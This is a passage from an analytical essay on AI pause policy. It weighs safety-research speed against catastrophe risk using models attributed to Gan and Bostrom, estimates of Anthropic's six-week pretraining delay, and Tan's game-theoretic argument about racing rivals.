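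Most of the inputs are judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of lead come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. So does the estimate that careful outside assessment would reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan turned that reduction into a speed of safety research by assuming the assessment was equivalent to a 12-month pause, which means each month of ordinary safety work cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Lower forecasts do not change the productivity limits, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

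The scenario is therefore poor evidence that a year of safety research would reduce the risk from 75 to 8 percent. Its more durable lesson is about what makes a pause worthwhile. If the lab resumes development at the same pace afterwards, the benefit of a short pause, per month, is

knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start of the scenario, ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, the remaining hazard totals 1.39, and a month's pause itself adds 0.002 to the hazard. Pausing for a month therefore reduces the total hazard by about 0.117. The benefit shrinks as models become more dangerous and less of the hazard remains, and it turns negative after about 16 of the 18 months. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause only adds risk.

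Later research might still be better, as Amodei's argument about 2023 suggests. Gan tested a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to begin a year-long pause moves to the ninth month, but waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 27 percent, from 30 percent if the pause begins immediately.

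If the regulator knew enough about productivity to rule out any value below the one in the scenario, the loss to customers from the promises would fall from 13 to 4.1 percent. But the regulator need not wait for that knowledge before acting. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies a simpler rule that fixes how a lab divides its computing power. In the cases tested, committing to such a rule before knowing how safety research works sacrifices little, unless safety work also speeds up capability research. That exception could matter a great deal, since much work on controlling models also makes them more useful.

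The models also assume that labs obey the rules and that the danger ends once the most capable AI arrives. A ceiling would require measuring the monthly hazard, which no test of current AI models can do.

### When waiting costs lives

A rival's progress is one reason to limit a pause. Bostrom (2026) considers another in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*: about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might prevent most of those deaths. He compares launching such an AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

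His simplest calculation counts only people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately therefore raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

1 − 40/1,400 = 97 percent

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

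These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. When safety research can reduce the risk, the best delay depends on how fast the risk falls. A rough calculation using Bostrom's life expectancies and an initial risk of 50 percent illustrates this.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately |
| 10% | After about 9 years |
| 90% | After about 20 months |

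Bostrom finds that the longest delays are best when safety research is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the AI is almost ready and then pausing briefly before its full release.

The conclusion depends heavily on whose lives are counted. Bostrom leaves out future generations and notes that earlier work that included them could justify very long delays. Life expectancy is also a strange guide to policy at the extremes, because maximizing it can mean taking a gamble that probably kills everyone, as long as people would live long enough if it succeeded. Bostrom's later models reduce this problem by giving less weight to distant or additional years of life. For instance, a discount rate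 of 3 percent a year lengthens the best delay when life after the launch is no better than life before it.

His paper is more useful as a warning about open-ended pauses. Advocates of a pause need to estimate how fast it would reduce the risk, and a small yearly reduction may not be enough for people who are old or ill now.

### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei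 proposed a law that would initially set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days, but he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of these measures the next day. The middle column of the table shows the median delays from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The last column applies the simple model from the start of this section, assuming that decisive evidence arrives at a constant rate and takes one year on average.

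| Measure | Median delay to advanced AI | Relative fall in the chance that evidence comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | Less than 1% |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | 2–4 weeks | 4–7% |
| 60–90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | 2–5 months | 15–34% |

The training delay has little effect on the timetable because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly low, and all the figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but the order of magnitude is hard to dispute given that other work can progress during the delay.

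*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the six weeks as very substantial. He pointed out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause may therefore lose a company much of its lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The pause could still be worthwhile if it prevents the theft of a model, even if nobody learns anything new about AI's dangers.

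Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), had said about earlier slowdowns that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and should use the time for serious preventive controls. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the leading company.

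### Do rivals remove the option to wait?

All of this assumes that someone who learns of a danger can choose to hold back. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that competition takes this choice away.

In a simplified example, two countries can each deploy a powerful AI that has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each country loses 1,000. If there is no disaster, the first country to deploy wins 100 and the other gets nothing. Deploying first has an expected value of −450, while letting the rival deploy first has an expected value of −500. Each country therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

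A worse disaster would not change the decision. If the loss were 10,000, the values would be −4,950 and −5,000, and going first would still be better by 50. The loss cancels out because each country suffers it no matter which one deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which competitors deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. He concludes that smaller disasters would not slow the race either, since the winner would still take everything. If he is right, the response time is effectively infinite, and even early, decisive evidence is useless.

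However, the cancellation holds only if one country's restraint has no effect on the total risk. In the example, if holding back lowered the chance of disaster from 50 to below 45 percent, perhaps because the rival then felt less need to hurry, each country would do better by waiting. If the disaster meant a loss of 10,000, a fall of just over half a percentage point would be enough. When restraint lowers the risk, then, the size of the disaster affects whether waiting is better, so evidence about that size matters too.

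The example has a second stable outcome, in which both countries hold back. If each is confident that the other will do so, deploying would lower its own payoff from zero to −450. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his starts with the rival already accelerating. The disagreement is largely about whether current competitors could still be persuaded to slow down, which neither model can settle.

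Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage or making the winner share the prize. In the example, an equal split would remove any gain from going first. A common speed limit would also address this problem. In Gan's model of competing labs, three labs race through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds them all lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4 percent. Gan set the strength of the competition to produce the assumed racing speed, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. When only one lab holds back, its rivals slow down only partially, and the risk falls much less.

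Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the strongest version of the objection, since a leading company did give up time without an agreement. But it gave up only a few weeks, which is weak evidence of what a company would do if waiting meant losing the race.

Whether a pause requires China's cooperation depends on how long it must last to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A domestic limit might provide much of the time he wants. Lifland expects safety to take many years of slower development, which is longer than any such lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail, he wants it to resume as slowly as it can without losing.
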